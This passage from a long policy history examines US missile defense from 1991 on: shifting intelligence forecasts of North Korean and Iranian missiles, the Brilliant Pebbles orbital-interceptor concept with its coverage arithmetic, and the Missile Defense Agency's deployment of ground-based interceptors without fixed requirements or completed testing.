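Congress accepted Bush's focus on a limited threat but not his whole system. In the Missile Defense Act of 1991, passed that December as the Soviet Union was dissolving, Congress and an administration agreed for the first time to prepare to deploy a missile defense. CSIS reports that the act set a goal of 100 interceptors at one site by 1996, as well as theater defenses. Congress kept orbiting interceptors out of the first deployment and encouraged the president to seek changes to the ABM Treaty that would permit more sites.

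Pentagon reviewers warned that the schedule overlapped stages of the work in a risky way, and in 1992 Congress amended the act to allow more time. By mid-1993 managers expected to open the site in 2004 at a cost of $21.8 billion. It would only partly defend the 48 contiguous states. Covering all 50 states would take five more sites, another $12.5 billion and a change to the treaty.

On 13 May 1993 Les Aspin, President Bill Clinton's first secretary of defense, announced "the end of the Star Wars era". He renamed the SDI Organization the Ballistic Missile Defense Organization and put theater defense first, defense of US territory second, and more advanced systems third. He said SDI's plans for space weapons had responded to a threat that had since receded.

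Aspin's change fits the evidence best of any in this period. Many countries had short-range missiles, Iraq had recently used some against American troops, and no new country had an ICBM. Yet the change saved very little money, because the Pentagon planned to spend the same sum as the year before on a different threat. Aspin cut the 1994 request from Bush's $6.4 billion to $3.8 billion, but according to GAO, Congress had appropriated exactly that amount for 1993. Within the total, the budget for defending US territory fell from over $2 billion to under $1 billion, by CSIS's account.

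### The 1995 Estimate

Republicans took control of Congress in 1995 and passed a defense bill that required a system protecting all 50 states by 2003. Clinton vetoed it, partly because such a system would probably violate the ABM Treaty. He also cited a new National Intelligence Estimate, the most authoritative type of forecast that American intelligence agencies produce together.

The CIA's *Emerging Missile Threats to North America During the Next 15 Years* (1995) considered 18 countries, excluding Russia, China, France and Britain. It concluded that none of the 18 would have a ballistic missile able to reach the contiguous 48 states or Canada by 2010. The government released the document in redacted form in 2024.

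The analysts' reasoning was mostly about engineering. North Korea was developing the Taepo Dong 2, with an estimated range of 4,000 to 6,000 kilometers, enough to reach parts of Alaska and the far western Hawaiian Islands. The agencies' estimates of the earliest date it could be operational ranged from 2000 to 2005. North Korea would need new engines and better guidance to reach targets farther away. The analysts thought Iran would need at least 15 years to build an ICBM, and that Iraq would need at least 15 even with substantial foreign help.

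The main judgment was more certain than the analysis behind it. Later in the document, the analysts acknowledged that North Korea might have an operational missile with a range of 8,000 to 10,000 kilometers, enough to reach the West Coast, as early as 2010. This would require a program more aggressive than they thought likely and faster than they thought possible. GAO's *Foreign Missile Threats* (1996) criticized the analysts for stating the main judgment with complete certainty when their own caveats did not support that certainty. It also said they should have explored less likely scenarios, such as countries ignoring the export controls on missile parts. Two estimates from 1993 had explored such scenarios more fully, although their conclusions did not contradict the new estimate.

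The forecast was now part of a budget fight. Arlen Specter, chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, said at a hearing that some in the administration had used it as the basis for deferring missile defense. Some members of Congress suspected that policymakers had influenced the analysts, and Congress ordered an independent review led by Robert Gates, a former director of central intelligence. The review, released as the CIA's *NIE 95-19* (1996), found no evidence of such influence and called the Estimate "politically naive" rather than politicized.

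Gates and his colleagues criticized the question the analysts had chosen. The Ballistic Missile Defense Organization had asked about the threat to the United States, and the military's Space Command had asked about North America and allies and troops abroad. The Estimate dealt only with North America, and the panel called its scant attention to Alaska and Hawaii "foolish from every possible perspective". The panel also thought the analysts had neglected motive, which matters because a government that wants a crude terror weapon can accept much lower accuracy than one that wants to hit a military base.

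The panel said, however, that the evidence for the forecast was stronger than the analysts had made it look. China had taken more than 20 years to develop an ICBM. Every country that had built a multistage long-range missile had flight-tested it, usually for years, and the panel could not imagine a government putting a nuclear warhead on an untested one. It judged that a developing country was unlikely to produce a new ICBM before 2010, even with foreign hardware and advice.

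### The Rumsfeld Commission's different question

In its defense authorization act for 1997, Congress had also set up a commission under Donald Rumsfeld, a former secretary of defense. Its *Executive Summary* (1998), published on 15 July, gave the nine members' unanimous conclusion that North Korea and Iran could each inflict major destruction on the United States within about five years of deciding to acquire the means. Iraq would need ten years. The members warned that the United States might not know about such a decision for several of those years.

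The analysts of 1995 had tried to say what would probably exist by a certain date, while the Rumsfeld Commission asked how quickly a government could get a missile once it had decided to. The commission counted a threat to any of the 50 states, and it assumed that such a government would accept a small number of missiles too unreliable and inaccurate for the US military. The analysts had called foreign help "a wild card", but the commission called it "a fact".

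Both answers could be right. If North Korea had decided in 2006 to build an ICBM and needed five years, it would have had one in 2011, as the commissioners said it could, and the analysts would still have been correct that there would be none by 2010. The analysts had to judge whether and when a government would decide to build one, while the commissioners took that decision as given and pointed out that it might be secret.

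The commissioners' approach is useful for planning a defense. If a defense takes six years to build and an enemy missile can appear with two years' warning, a government that waits for the warning will be four years late. But an estimate of this kind doesn't include how likely the missile is. It is also very hard to prove wrong, because as long as no missile appears, people who defend the estimate can say that the five years have not started.

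The commissioners also disagreed with the Gates panel's view that a country would flight-test a missile for years before deploying it. North Korea had reportedly tested its No Dong missile only once, in 1993, and the commissioners believed it had then deployed the missile long before Washington noticed. This counts against the panel's view. However, the No Dong had a single stage and a range of 1,300 kilometers, and an ICBM is much harder to get right.

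### North Korea's launch and the 1999 Act

Within seven weeks of the report, two launches seemed to confirm it. The Heritage Foundation's *Assessing the Intelligence Community's Report on the Missile Threat* dates Iran's test of the Shahab-3, which had the same range as the No Dong, to 21 July 1998. On 31 August North Korea launched a three-stage Taepo Dong 1 over Japan in a failed attempt to put a satellite in orbit. The commissioners had a point about how hard it was to see what North Korea was building, because American intelligence had not known about the third stage until it flew. Officials admitted this a year later in the next full Estimate, *Foreign Missile Developments and the Ballistic Missile Threat to the United States*.

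In that September 1999 Estimate, the agencies took the commission's recommendations into account. Besides the existing Russian and Chinese forces, they now expected a North Korean ICBM threat by 2015, thought an Iranian one probable and considered an Iraqi one possible. Part of the change from 1995 came from a new definition. Thielmann (2003) explains in *Rumsfeld Reprise?* that the analysts had previously dated a threat from when a missile was ready for military use. They now dated it from the first flight test of a missile or a space launcher, so the same rocket would count as a threat earlier without any change in North Korea or Iran.

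Thielmann also objects that the Estimate emphasized what "could" happen over what analysts thought likely. Readers had to look hard to find that the total missile threat to the United States would fall by thousands of warheads by 2015, because Russia was retiring so many of its own. Thielmann is not neutral, since he had worked in the State Department's intelligence bureau, the only agency that publicly dissented. In February 2001 the bureau's representative told the Senate that, of the states seeking long-range missiles, only North Korea could threaten US territory in that decade, and only if it ended its moratorium on long-range tests.

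Before the new Estimate came out, Congress passed the National Missile Defense Act, which Clinton signed in July 1999. The act made it national policy to deploy an effective defense of US territory against limited attack "as soon as is technologically possible". It did not specify the attacker or how many missiles counted as limited, so the policy no longer depended on any particular forecast.

The Clinton administration specified how large an attack its system should stop, and the numbers were small. CSIS describes a first stage of 20 interceptors to stop five missiles without countermeasures, and a last stage of 250 interceptors to stop up to 20 missiles. SDI's planners had planned for attacks of thousands of warheads in 1987 and about 200 in 1991.

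On 1 September 2000 Clinton left the decision on deployment to the next president. Two of the system's three intercept attempts had failed, and he said he did not have enough confidence in the technology or in how the whole system would work. Russia and several allies also opposed the plan. Officials recognized a greater threat than they had in 1995, but that was not enough to decide whether to deploy.

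President George W. Bush had campaigned on building a wider missile defense and on leaving the ABM Treaty if Russia would not change it. On 13 December 2001 he gave the required six months' notice, and the United States withdrew on 13 June 2002. The notice cited states and other groups seeking weapons of mass destruction, and states developing long-range missiles. It came three months after the September 11 attacks, in which terrorists used airliners, and North Korea had not flown a long-range missile since 1998.

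### What North Korea and Iran later built

| Country | 1995 Estimate | Rumsfeld Commission, 1998 | 1999 Estimate | Later record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea | Unlikely to have a missile that could reach the 48 states by 2010 | About five years after a decision | Most likely a threat by 2015 | First ICBM flight in July 2017 |
| Iran | No ICBM in less than 15 years | About five years after a decision | Probably a threat by 2015 | No ICBM flight test by 2025 |
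| Iraq | At least 15 years, even with foreign help | Ten years after a decision | Possibly a threat by 2015 | None before the US-led invasion of 2003 |

The main judgment of 1995 proved correct for the full 15 years it covered. Where the analysts were wrong about North Korea, they were too pessimistic. They had thought the Taepo Dong 2 might be operational between 2000 and 2005, but it first flew in July 2006 and failed in less than a minute. Cheney's 1991 prediction was also wrong.

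The commission's five-year forecast ran from each government's decision to acquire the missiles, so nobody can check it without knowing when each one decided. But the commissioners also wrote that North Korea and Iran each placed "a high priority on threatening U.S. territory" and were already pursuing the missiles to do it. If they were right, the five years had ended by 2003. That summer, Thielmann found that neither country had tested a missile with even half the range of an ICBM. He concluded that the commission had been wrong about the two countries' intentions, their speed or both.

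Whether the 1999 Estimate was right about North Korea depends on the definition of a threat. North Korea put a satellite into orbit in December 2012 with a rocket related to the Taepo Dong 2. The forecast therefore came true before 2015 under the rule that a space launcher's first flight was enough, but not under the older rule, which required a missile ready for use.

Supporters of the commission can fairly answer that North Korea did build the weapon. By the end of 2017 it had tested a missile with enough range to reach any part of the United States, which the Estimate did not cover because it stopped at 2010. The commissioners were right about where North Korea was heading, but their timing was far too early if North Korea decided to build the missile in the 1990s. They also worried that there might be little or no warning, but eleven years passed between the first flight of the Taepo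 Dong 2 and the first flight of an ICBM, with several observable launches in between. The Gates panel had expected this when it said that a country would have to test.

### Did the program follow the threat?

If the program simply followed the threat, evidence of each new danger should come before the decision it was used to justify. The 1993 reorganization clearly fits this pattern, because Iraq had already fired Scuds in the 1991 Gulf War. GPALS fits it only partly. The Soviet Union had lost its hold on Eastern Europe by the end of 1989, and its internal disorder was clear in 1990. But in May 1991 SDIO still reported that five or six new Soviet long-range missiles were in development, and thought the Soviets could probably cover their critical targets even after the planned arms cuts. A massive attack had become less likely but was still possible, and GPALS could not have stopped it.

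The other reading is that the program's supporters looked for a threat it could meet. Several dates support this. Advisers and senators were proposing limited defenses in 1988, when the Soviet Union was still the only enemy under serious discussion. GAO named two forces acting on SDI around 1990, and one was the progress of Brilliant Pebbles rather than anything an enemy had done. Most of GPALS's main weapons against long-range missiles came from Phase I. In 1995 Congress voted for a deployment deadline, although the latest intelligence judgment was that no new country would be able to reach the 48 states with a missile for 15 years. The official assessment that supported such a deadline came two and a half years later, from a commission that the same Congress had created.

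That reading goes too far if it means that the program's managers could choose their own threat. The Ballistic Missile Defense Organization was one of the two bodies that requested the 1995 Estimate, and the answer hurt its case. In 1993 Aspin had already made the defense of US territory, SDI's original purpose, a second priority. North Korea's 1998 launch was real, and it surprised the intelligence agencies.

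The dates fit the more limited claim that the Soviet decline gave Washington a good reason to stop planning for thousands of warheads, but not to defend US territory against countries that had no missile able to reach it. The case for that defense depended on a forecast, and from 1995 to 1999 politicians who already wanted the defense kept asking for new forecasts until they got one that supported it. Whether this was adaptation or drift depends mainly on how far ahead of a threat a defense should be built. Someone who thinks it must be ready before the first enemy missile flies can justify starting in 1999, and even leaving the treaty in 2002. But the same argument would justify a defense against almost any country with a rocket program, and the 1999 Act set no limit on how far to take it.

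## Keeping the same weapon for a new purpose: interceptors in orbit

SDI's planners accepted a lower interception rate in 1987 and planned for a smaller enemy in 1991, but both times they kept a layer of interceptors in orbit. Bill Davis thought this was the program's central mistake. By his account, the program stayed committed to weapons in space even though the threat, mission, system and technology had all changed since 1983. The idea of putting interceptors in orbit was more than twenty years old when SDI began.

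### From BAMBI to Brilliant Pebbles

In 1958 the Pentagon's new Advanced Research Projects Agency began Project Defender, a search for ways to stop ballistic missiles. Engineers had considered orbiting defenses impractical because interceptors with nuclear warheads were too heavy (Baucom 2003, *Space and Missile Defense*). Studies in 1960 suggested that a light interceptor could destroy a missile by colliding with it, which would cut the weight in orbit about a hundredfold. The resulting designs shared the name BAMBI, for ballistic missile boost intercept.

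One BAMBI design had 500 satellites of 30 tons each, orbiting at 250 miles (about 400 kilometers). Each satellite would carry 140 interceptors, for a total of 70,000. An interceptor would spread a wire web studded with one-gram pellets in front of the missile to tear open its fuel tanks. Infrared guidance had to improve by several orders of magnitude for this to work. A Defender paper of July 1960, which Baucom quotes, warned that the system would need many thousands of interceptors, but at any moment "only a small fraction will be in a position to attack". Every later version has had the same problem. The agency eventually dropped BAMBI.

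The Space-Based Interceptor of 1987, with its Phase I carrier satellites, was a smaller version of the same design. Davis recalls critics calling it a reincarnation of BAMBI. It was expensive, and a single Soviet anti-satellite weapon could destroy a carrier and everything on board.

Brilliant Pebbles, the interceptors that replaced the carriers, were the idea of Lowell Wood, a physicist at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. Each would orbit inside a "life jacket" that supplied power and communications until an attack began. Wood thought that an effective interceptor could weigh as little as 1.5 kilograms and, with mass production and mostly commercial electronics, cost as little as $100,000. At that price, even the 100,000 interceptors in Wood's worst case would cost $10 billion, and he considered 7,000 a more reasonable number.

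In 1989 JASON, a group of scientists who advise the government, found no obvious technical flaw that would rule out Brilliant Pebbles. But it warned of serious countermeasures and said the commercial parts might not survive nearby nuclear explosions. SDIO adopted the weapon in January 1990, a change that GAO's *SDI Needs Stable Design and Adequate Testing* (1990) called dramatic. SDIO chose Brilliant Pebbles because it looked cheaper than the carriers and harder for the Soviet Union to destroy, but a year later the weapon no longer had to stop a massive Soviet attack.

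### Why most interceptors are out of reach

A satellite 400 kilometers up circles the Earth in about an hour and a half and cannot hover over a launch site. A short calculation gives the approximate number of interceptors a defender needs to keep one within reach. Suppose an interceptor flies at speed *v* and has time *t* before the missile's engines stop. It can then reach any missile within a distance *vt*. On the sphere where the satellites orbit, that distance marks out a circle with an area of π(*vt*)². The whole sphere has an area of 4π*R*², where *R* is the distance from the center of the Earth. If the interceptors are evenly spread, the number needed for an average of one within reach is the second area divided by the first:

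*N* = (2*R* / *vt*)²

A realistic estimate can use the American Physical Society's figures of three to five minutes for the boost phase and 5 kilometers a second for a fast interceptor launched from the surface. The estimate here assumes that an interceptor in orbit has the same speed, starts at an altitude of 400 kilometers (so *R* is about 6,770 kilometers) and launches one minute after the missile's engines ignite. Against a missile that burns for three minutes, the interceptor has 120 seconds and can cover 600 kilometers. *N* is then (13,540 / 600)², or about 510.

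| Missile burns for | Interceptor can cover | Interceptors in orbit for an average of one within reach | The same for ten missiles launched together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 1,200 km | 130 | 1,300 |
| 4 minutes | 900 km | 230 | 2,300 |
| 3 minutes | 600 km | 510 | 5,100 |
| 2 minutes | 300 km | 2,040 | 20,400 |

Because the time is squared, a small delay greatly increases the number of interceptors needed. If commanders take another 30 seconds to authorize a launch against the three-minute missile, the number rises from 510 to about 900.

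The last column is ten times the one before it because each interceptor can hit only one missile. If ten missiles take off from the same area at about the same time, ten interceptors must be within reach, and the hundreds over other continents are too far away to reach them. Putting several interceptors on each satellite helps against such a salvo but does not widen the coverage. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *24 Space-Based Missile Defense Satellites Cannot Defend Against ICBMs* points out that interceptors on the same satellite are all out of range together.

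These numbers are mostly too low. They leave out the time an interceptor needs to accelerate, and an average of one interceptor within reach still allows gaps. If the satellites were scattered at random, there would be no interceptor within reach 37 percent of the time. Planners can narrow the gaps by spacing the satellites regularly, and can choose orbits that spend more time over certain latitudes.

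More detailed studies give similar or higher figures. The National Academy of Sciences estimated in 2012 that defending against a single slow, liquid-fueled North Korean missile would take several hundred interceptors, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists (2015), a group critical of these weapons. An earlier American Physical Society study, *Boost-Phase Intercept Systems for National Missile Defense* (Barton, Falcone and colleagues, 2004), put the number at many hundreds or thousands for limited coverage. For ten ICBMs launched almost at once, the Congressional Budget Office recently estimated about 7,800 satellites, according to *How Golden Dome's space-based missile interceptors would work* (Scoles, 2026).

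### Davis's mismatch argument

Davis argued that such a large investment made the most sense against thousands of missiles. A single hit on a Soviet SS-18 during the boost phase could remove ten warheads. Soviet missile fields were also spread across a huge country, so different parts of the constellation could attack different fields at the same time. In the early 1980s there also seemed to be no other way to thin out an attack that would overwhelm any ground defense.

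Each change of goal weakened this case. Davis believed that ground-based interceptors could meet the Phase I requirement alone. Davis judged two of the threats that GPALS covered, accidental and unauthorized launches, too small to justify the cost of Brilliant Pebbles. Most missiles in developing countries had short ranges, and the weapon was only marginally capable against those. SDIO itself told Congress in 1991 that Brilliant Pebbles could intercept missiles with ranges above about 600 kilometers, but that some shorter-range missiles stopped burning too early and too low for it to reach them during boost.

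In the Department of Defense's case for the weapon, *Conceptual and Burden Sharing Issues Related to Space-Based Ballistic Missile Defense Interceptors* (1992), the expected attack had shrunk to a few percent of its former size, but the constellation had shrunk only to a quarter. The constellation shrank less partly because the standard of protection was stricter, and partly because stopping even a small attack requires enough satellites to have a few in the right place.

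A thousand interceptors would still have been too few to stop, during the boost phase, some of the attacks in the Pentagon's report. In one example, a submarine fires 20 missiles in quick succession, each with ten warheads. By the calculation above, about two interceptors would be within reach if the missiles burned for three minutes, and about four if they burned for four minutes. If four interceptors each destroyed a missile, 160 warheads would remain.

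Brilliant Pebbles therefore had to be able to attack missiles after their engines stopped. The original design could already attack while a missile was releasing its warheads. In his March 1990 review, Henry Cooper suggested also using it in midcourse. Baucom notes that Wood had deliberately confined the weapon to the early part of the flight, where it could find its target easily and avoid the decoy problem. SDIO expected decoys to be less of a problem in a limited attack, because there would be fewer objects to sort through. Even so, the new mission relied less on attacking missiles in the boost phase, which was the main reason for putting interceptors in orbit.

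Brilliant Pebbles had been chosen because its interceptors were hard to destroy. That mattered less against a limited strike than it had against the Soviet Union, because SDIO did not expect a limited strike to begin with an attack on American satellites.

The order of events suggests that officials fitted the mission and the weapon to each other rather than choosing the best weapon for the mission. SDIO adopted Brilliant Pebbles two months before Cooper's review proposed a limited defense centered on orbiting interceptors. SDIO did commission a new design study for GPALS. Davis says the study exposed the weapon's limits and officials included the weapon in their plans anyway, but does not quote the study.

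Davis favored ground-based interceptors and so was not a neutral judge. Spending to 1993 was also more even than the white paper's complaints suggest. By GAO's figures, $1.93 billion went to the two orbiting interceptors and $1.70 billion to the two ground-based ones meant to protect US territory.

Future plans were a better sign of the program's priorities. At a Senate hearing in April 1992, Sam Nunn accused Cooper, by then SDI's director, of planning to spend $2.6 billion on Brilliant Pebbles, which Congress had excluded from the first deployment. Nunn also complained that SDIO had cut back a ground-launched sensor that would have made the North Dakota site more effective. Cooper replied that the sensor would add about $1 billion to the program's cost, and that the share for orbiting interceptors followed Congress's division of the money. Both had a point, since the 1991 act that excluded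 the weapon also called for "robust funding" of research on it.

### The case for staying in orbit

Supporters had good answers to some of these objections. Hitting a missile during boost destroys it before it can release decoys, which is useful against an attack of any size. The advantage Davis emphasized, destroying many warheads at once, matters less when each enemy missile carries only one. Williams and Dahlgren (2022) point out in *Boost-Phase Missile Defense* that even well-known critics of the present American systems have favored some form of boost-phase defense. The practical difficulty is reaching the missile in time. Kleppner, Lamb and Mosher report in *Boost-Phase Defense Against Intercontinental Ballistic Missiles* that the American Physical Society's study found this very difficult at best and sometimes impractical.

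Orbiting interceptors also cover the whole world. In 1991 a Pentagon official imagined an Iraqi missile that could travel 4,500 kilometers and hit most of Western Europe. Protecting every possible target from the ground would require interceptors "everywhere", whereas a constellation passes over all of them. This is an advantage if the United States wants to defend other countries against missiles of that range, though Davis objected that no international body had approved such a mission. A government that only wants to protect its own territory from one or two countries would have to pay for global coverage even though it doesn't need most of it.

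SDIO, though, estimated that an orbiting layer of 1,000 Brilliant Pebbles would cost about $10 billion in 1988 dollars, compared with $22 billion for the ground-based defense of the United States, including its radars and tracking satellites. If these figures were right, they seriously weakened Davis's argument. But nobody had built the weapon, and GAO warned in 1992 that the estimates of its effectiveness relied on simulations with many unproven assumptions.

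The cost estimates also look optimistic in light of later work. Cooper estimated that 1,000 interceptors would cost $11 billion in 1991 dollars, including 20 years of operation and one full replacement. In 2011 the Institute for Defense Analyses, which does research for the Pentagon, estimated that 960 satellites would cost about $282 billion over 20 years, according to CSIS's *What Can 24 Satellites Do for U.S. Missile Defense?*. Adjusted for inflation, Cooper's figure is only about $18 billion in 2011 dollars. The two designs differed, but a fifteenfold difference in cost is hard to explain by design alone.

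Launch is now much cheaper. *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (2026), from FPRI, a Philadelphia foreign-policy institute, contrasts the launch demands of Brilliant Pebbles, which were extreme for their time, with what SpaceX and other companies offer today. Cheaper launches reduce the cost of every interceptor in the constellation, so cost estimates from before about 2015 are probably too high for a system built now. They don't reduce the number of interceptors needed, however, and an enemy can increase that number by building missiles that burn faster. In the table, cutting the burn time from three minutes to two quadruples the size of the constellation. According to an article in Defense One (2026), Russia, China and North Korea will probably respond in this way, and using the interceptors in midcourse instead would bring back the decoy problem.

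### The ground-based alternative

The Army had meanwhile developed a weapon better suited to defending against a small attack. After Safeguard closed, it concentrated on interceptors that could destroy a warhead by colliding with it above the atmosphere. This work led to the Homing Overlay Experiment of June 1984, in which a test vehicle struck an unarmed warhead over the Pacific. SDI's managers quickly took a share of the credit, although the Army had started the project six years before SDI existed.

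Davis regarded this test as the real breakthrough of SDI's early years. Safeguard's nuclear-armed interceptors could protect only small areas. The new technology needed no nuclear explosion and let interceptors engage warheads beyond the horizon of ground-based radars. It went into a design called ERIS, which SDI later renamed the Ground-Based Interceptor. Davis expected that weapon to protect the whole continental United States from one site. Today's Ground-based Midcourse Defense uses interceptors that have the same name and work in the same way.

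A ground-based interceptor stays where it is useful, so the defender can match the number of interceptors to the size of the attack. The first stage of the Clinton administration's plan had 20 interceptors for five missiles. If five missiles launched together and burned for three minutes, a defender would need about 2,500 interceptors in orbit to have an average of five within reach. This comparison favors ground-based interceptors because Clinton's planners assumed missiles without countermeasures. Realistic decoys would use up the 20 interceptors much faster, the problem that boost-phase weapons are meant to avoid.

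### Cancellation and revivals

Congress cut the 1993 budget for orbiting interceptors to $300 million, from $465 million the year before. Two flight tests of Brilliant Pebbles had also failed. In August 1990 a faulty bolt on the rocket made the experimenters lose their data after 81 seconds, and in October 1992 safety officers destroyed a failing booster less than a minute after launch. The interceptor did not cause either failure, and neither test was an attempt to hit a target, so the tests provided little evidence about whether the weapon would work.

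SDIO transferred the project to the Air Force in December 1992 as a technology demonstration. Les Aspin cut its budget again in early 1993, and managers ordered all work to stop that December. Some of the technology flew a few weeks later on Clementine, a probe that spent about two months orbiting the Moon.

The American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty in 2002 removed the main legal obstacle to orbiting interceptors but did not bring them back. President George W. Bush wanted a working defense as soon as possible, and the ground-based system was closer to ready. Baucom, then the Missile Defense Agency's historian, expected the interceptors to "wait in the wings until better technologies and a new strategic setting" revived them.

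Planners later proposed other uses for orbital interceptors. The 2011 study also estimated that a "limited" layer of 24 satellites would cost $26 billion. With so few satellites, one would be close enough to intercept a missile with a three-minute boost phase about 5 percent of the time. The Union of Concerned Scientists concluded that the layer was meant to stop Chinese anti-ship missiles in midcourse, not to provide boost-phase defense.

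In the defense act for fiscal year 2019, Congress told the Missile Defense Agency to investigate a "regionally focused" interceptor in space, and the Pentagon's 2019 Missile Defense Review included orbiting interceptors among its options. A regional mission uses orbiting interceptors inefficiently because they cannot stay over one region. Planners can choose orbits that favor a band of latitudes, but satellites that pass over North Korea still spend most of their time over other countries and the oceans. By the end of 2024, the United States had not deployed an interceptor in orbit.

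## Deploying without a fixed requirement: the ground-based system since 2002

The Clinton administration had specified how many attacking missiles each stage of its planned defense of US territory should stop, from five in the first stage to 20 in the last. George W. Bush's officials considered many other designs but went ahead with the Clinton-era ones, which they thought were the most mature. They dropped the numbers, however, and CSIS describes the mission of the resulting system, Ground-based Midcourse Defense (GMD), as intercepting an "undefined number" of missiles from North Korea and Iran.

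If no requirement sets how many missiles a system must stop, a system that can stop even one may count as a success, whereas a system required to stop five has failed if it can stop only two.

### Rumsfeld's memorandum

On 2 January 2002, Secretary of Defense Donald Rumsfeld signed a memorandum that turned the Ballistic Missile Defense Organization into the Missile Defense Agency. According to the Department of Defense's *DOD Establishes Missile Defense Agency* (2002), the agency's first priority was to defend the United States, its forces abroad and its allies from ballistic missiles. The second was to build layers of defense against missiles of every range in every phase of flight. Neither priority included a number of missiles or a required interception rate.

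Rumsfeld also released the agency from the usual rules for buying weapons. Normally, military commanders write an operational requirements document that sets out what a new weapon must do. The contractor and the armed service then test the weapon while they develop it. Finally, an independent office under the director of operational test and evaluation tests it in conditions as close to combat as possible and judges whether it is effective. By law, the Pentagon cannot go beyond a low rate of production until the office has done this.

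*Big Dreams Still Need Oversight*, by the Washington watchdog group POGO, reports that missile defense no longer needed requirements documents and that the agency's director controlled all testing before production. The independent tester, Thomas Christie, had to negotiate for test data piece by piece. Christie told a Senate subcommittee in March 2002 that the law required his office to evaluate an aircraft such as the F-22 before the Pentagon produced and deployed it, but that missile defense was "different". He still expected to be able to do his job.

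POGO compared the new arrangement to the Sergeant York, an antiaircraft gun that the Army had hurried into production with little supervision. The Army ordered 146 of the guns in 1982 and 1983, although the prototype could not consistently find or hit its targets. Caspar Weinberger canceled the program in 1985, after the Army had spent more than $1 billion. But officials could judge the gun against the Army's written requirements, and they had none for the ground-based interceptors when those went into their silos.

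### Capability-based development

Lieutenant General Ronald Kadish, who ran the agency and its predecessor, defended the new method before Congress. In *The Ballistic Missile Defense Program*, Kadish (2001) said that he did not intend to "lock ourselves into a highly stylized architecture". In March 2002 he explained more fully to senators that a conventional program designs its weapon against one specified threat, and if the threat changes, the redesign causes delay and extra cost. Kadish did not want each new threat to reopen the program's *baseline*, its dated record of promised performance, cost and schedule. Under what officials called *capability-based* development, the agency would instead assume a wide range of enemy capabilities, field what it had ready, and improve it over time.

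That December Bush ordered the Pentagon to begin deployment in 2004. In the White House's *National Policy on Ballistic Missile Defense* (2002), he wrote that the United States "will not have a final, fixed missile defense architecture" and that the number and location of its weapons would change. He called this fully consistent with the 1999 National Missile Defense Act. But the act required the government to deploy an *effective* system as soon as technology allowed. Bush ordered deployment at the earliest possible date using the best technologies available, an instruction that could be met with technology that was not effective.

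Kadish had a good reason for wanting flexibility. Official forecasts of the missile threat had changed completely between 1995 and 1999, and a design tied to either forecast would have needed rework. But Clinton's plan was also supposed to grow with the threat, and it still set a minimum that the first stage had to meet. Uncertainty about how large an attack might become is a reason to leave the upper limit open, but not to drop the minimum. The administration announced the change openly, but its reasons did not support dropping the minimum, and in that respect the change was goal drift.

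Supporters of the agency see the exemptions as a strength. The Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance (2022) argued that missile defense advanced fastest under independent organizations such as SDIO and the early Missile Defense Agency, and that the armed services prefer narrower, short-term projects. It wanted the Pentagon to restore the agency's original freedom to set detailed performance requirements without approval from the Joint Requirements Oversight Council, a panel of senior officers.

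The Pentagon had taken back only part of that freedom. In 2022 GAO found that military commanders had gained more say over requirements, but that the Pentagon still relied on the agency to identify its own operational-level requirements. A later Department of Defense directive treats all of missile defense as a single program whose parts evolve in "a development continuum". The legal duty to test applies when a weapon moves from limited to full production, and a weapon that stays in development may never reach that point.

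### Interceptors before tests

The agency met Bush's deadline. In September 2004 it declared that limited defensive operations had begun, with five interceptors at Fort Greely in Alaska and an upgraded radar in the Aleutian Islands. By the end of 2008 it had 24 interceptors in silos. Mostly Missile Defense's *GMD Flight Tests of Operationally-Configured Interceptors* (2012) dates the first flight of an interceptor built like the deployed ones to December 2005, more than a year after the agency put the first interceptor in a silo. The American Physical Society found that the agency had installed most of its interceptors before their design had succeeded in any intercept test.

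General Larry Welch had already cautioned against a "rush to failure" in 1998, when he led a review of the test program. The concern was that a failed flight test could delay a program by more time than the skipped preparation had saved. William Cohen, Clinton's last secretary of defense, accepted the criticism in part. He moved the target date for deployment from 2003 to 2005, though Pentagon analysts had suggested 2007.

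Philip Coyle, the Pentagon's chief tester before Christie, reached a similar conclusion in August 2000. He compared the planned tests with what the system would have to do in a war, and found them too few and too artificial to support a decision to deploy. A month earlier, an intercept attempt had failed because the kill vehicle, the part of the interceptor that collides with the warhead, never separated from its booster. Investigators blamed an electronic processor that was not new technology. Clinton put off the deployment decision on 1 September. Two years later, Bush wrote in his directive that recent test results had been "impressive".

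Welch and Coyle turned out to be right about the schedule. According to the American Physical Society, defense officials later acknowledged that externally imposed deadlines and weak oversight had caused serious design and reliability problems. Hurrying did give the United States some interceptors by the time North Korea first launched its Taepo Dong 2 in July 2006, but no interceptor of the deployed type had yet hit a target.

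### The argument about decoys

Even a perfectly reliable interceptor fails if it hits a decoy instead of the warhead. In April 2000 a group of physicists and engineers working with the Union of Concerned Scientists and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) studied how a country able to build an ICBM could defeat Clinton's planned system. They relied on basic physics and published information, and assumed that the United States would complete the whole system, including its nine high-resolution X-band radars. They examined hiding the warhead in a balloon released among empty ones, and covering it with a shroud cooled by liquid nitrogen to make it very hard for an infrared sensor to detect. They concluded that such a country could use these methods to defeat even the complete system.

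American intelligence agencies had partly agreed the year before. According to the American Physical Society, the agencies thought new missile powers would probably have developed balloon decoys, radar jammers and ways of breaking up the spent booster by the time they flight-tested ICBMs. They also thought Russia and China would probably sell the technology. North Korea has since shown that it can deliberately break up a rocket stage. If it did this to the last stage of an ICBM, some of the fragments could look like a warhead on radar. A country might need a flight test to be confident in decoys that copy a warhead, but it could use ground tests, which nobody would see, for balloons that conceal one. The lack of observed decoy tests is therefore only weak evidence that North Korea has no decoys.

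A nuclear explosion in space could also block the system's main tracking radars. The American Physical Society calculates that one megaton detonated at an altitude of 400 kilometers would create a cloud of ionized gas more than 400 kilometers wide, which the radar signals could not penetrate.

The National Academies, which advise the government on science, thought in 2012 that only a thorough redesign could make the midcourse system much better. They wanted new interceptors and several X-band radars along the likely flight paths from North Korea and Iran. Radars and infrared sensors would track the same objects for a long time and combine their data. The defense would fire, check the result, and fire again only if the warhead had survived. The Pentagon apparently judged starting over infeasible and has made smaller improvements instead. The large new radar it built in Alaska uses a longer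 wavelength than X-band and so provides less detail, and gaps in X-band coverage remain. The system that critics doubted in 2000 would therefore have had better sensors than the current one.

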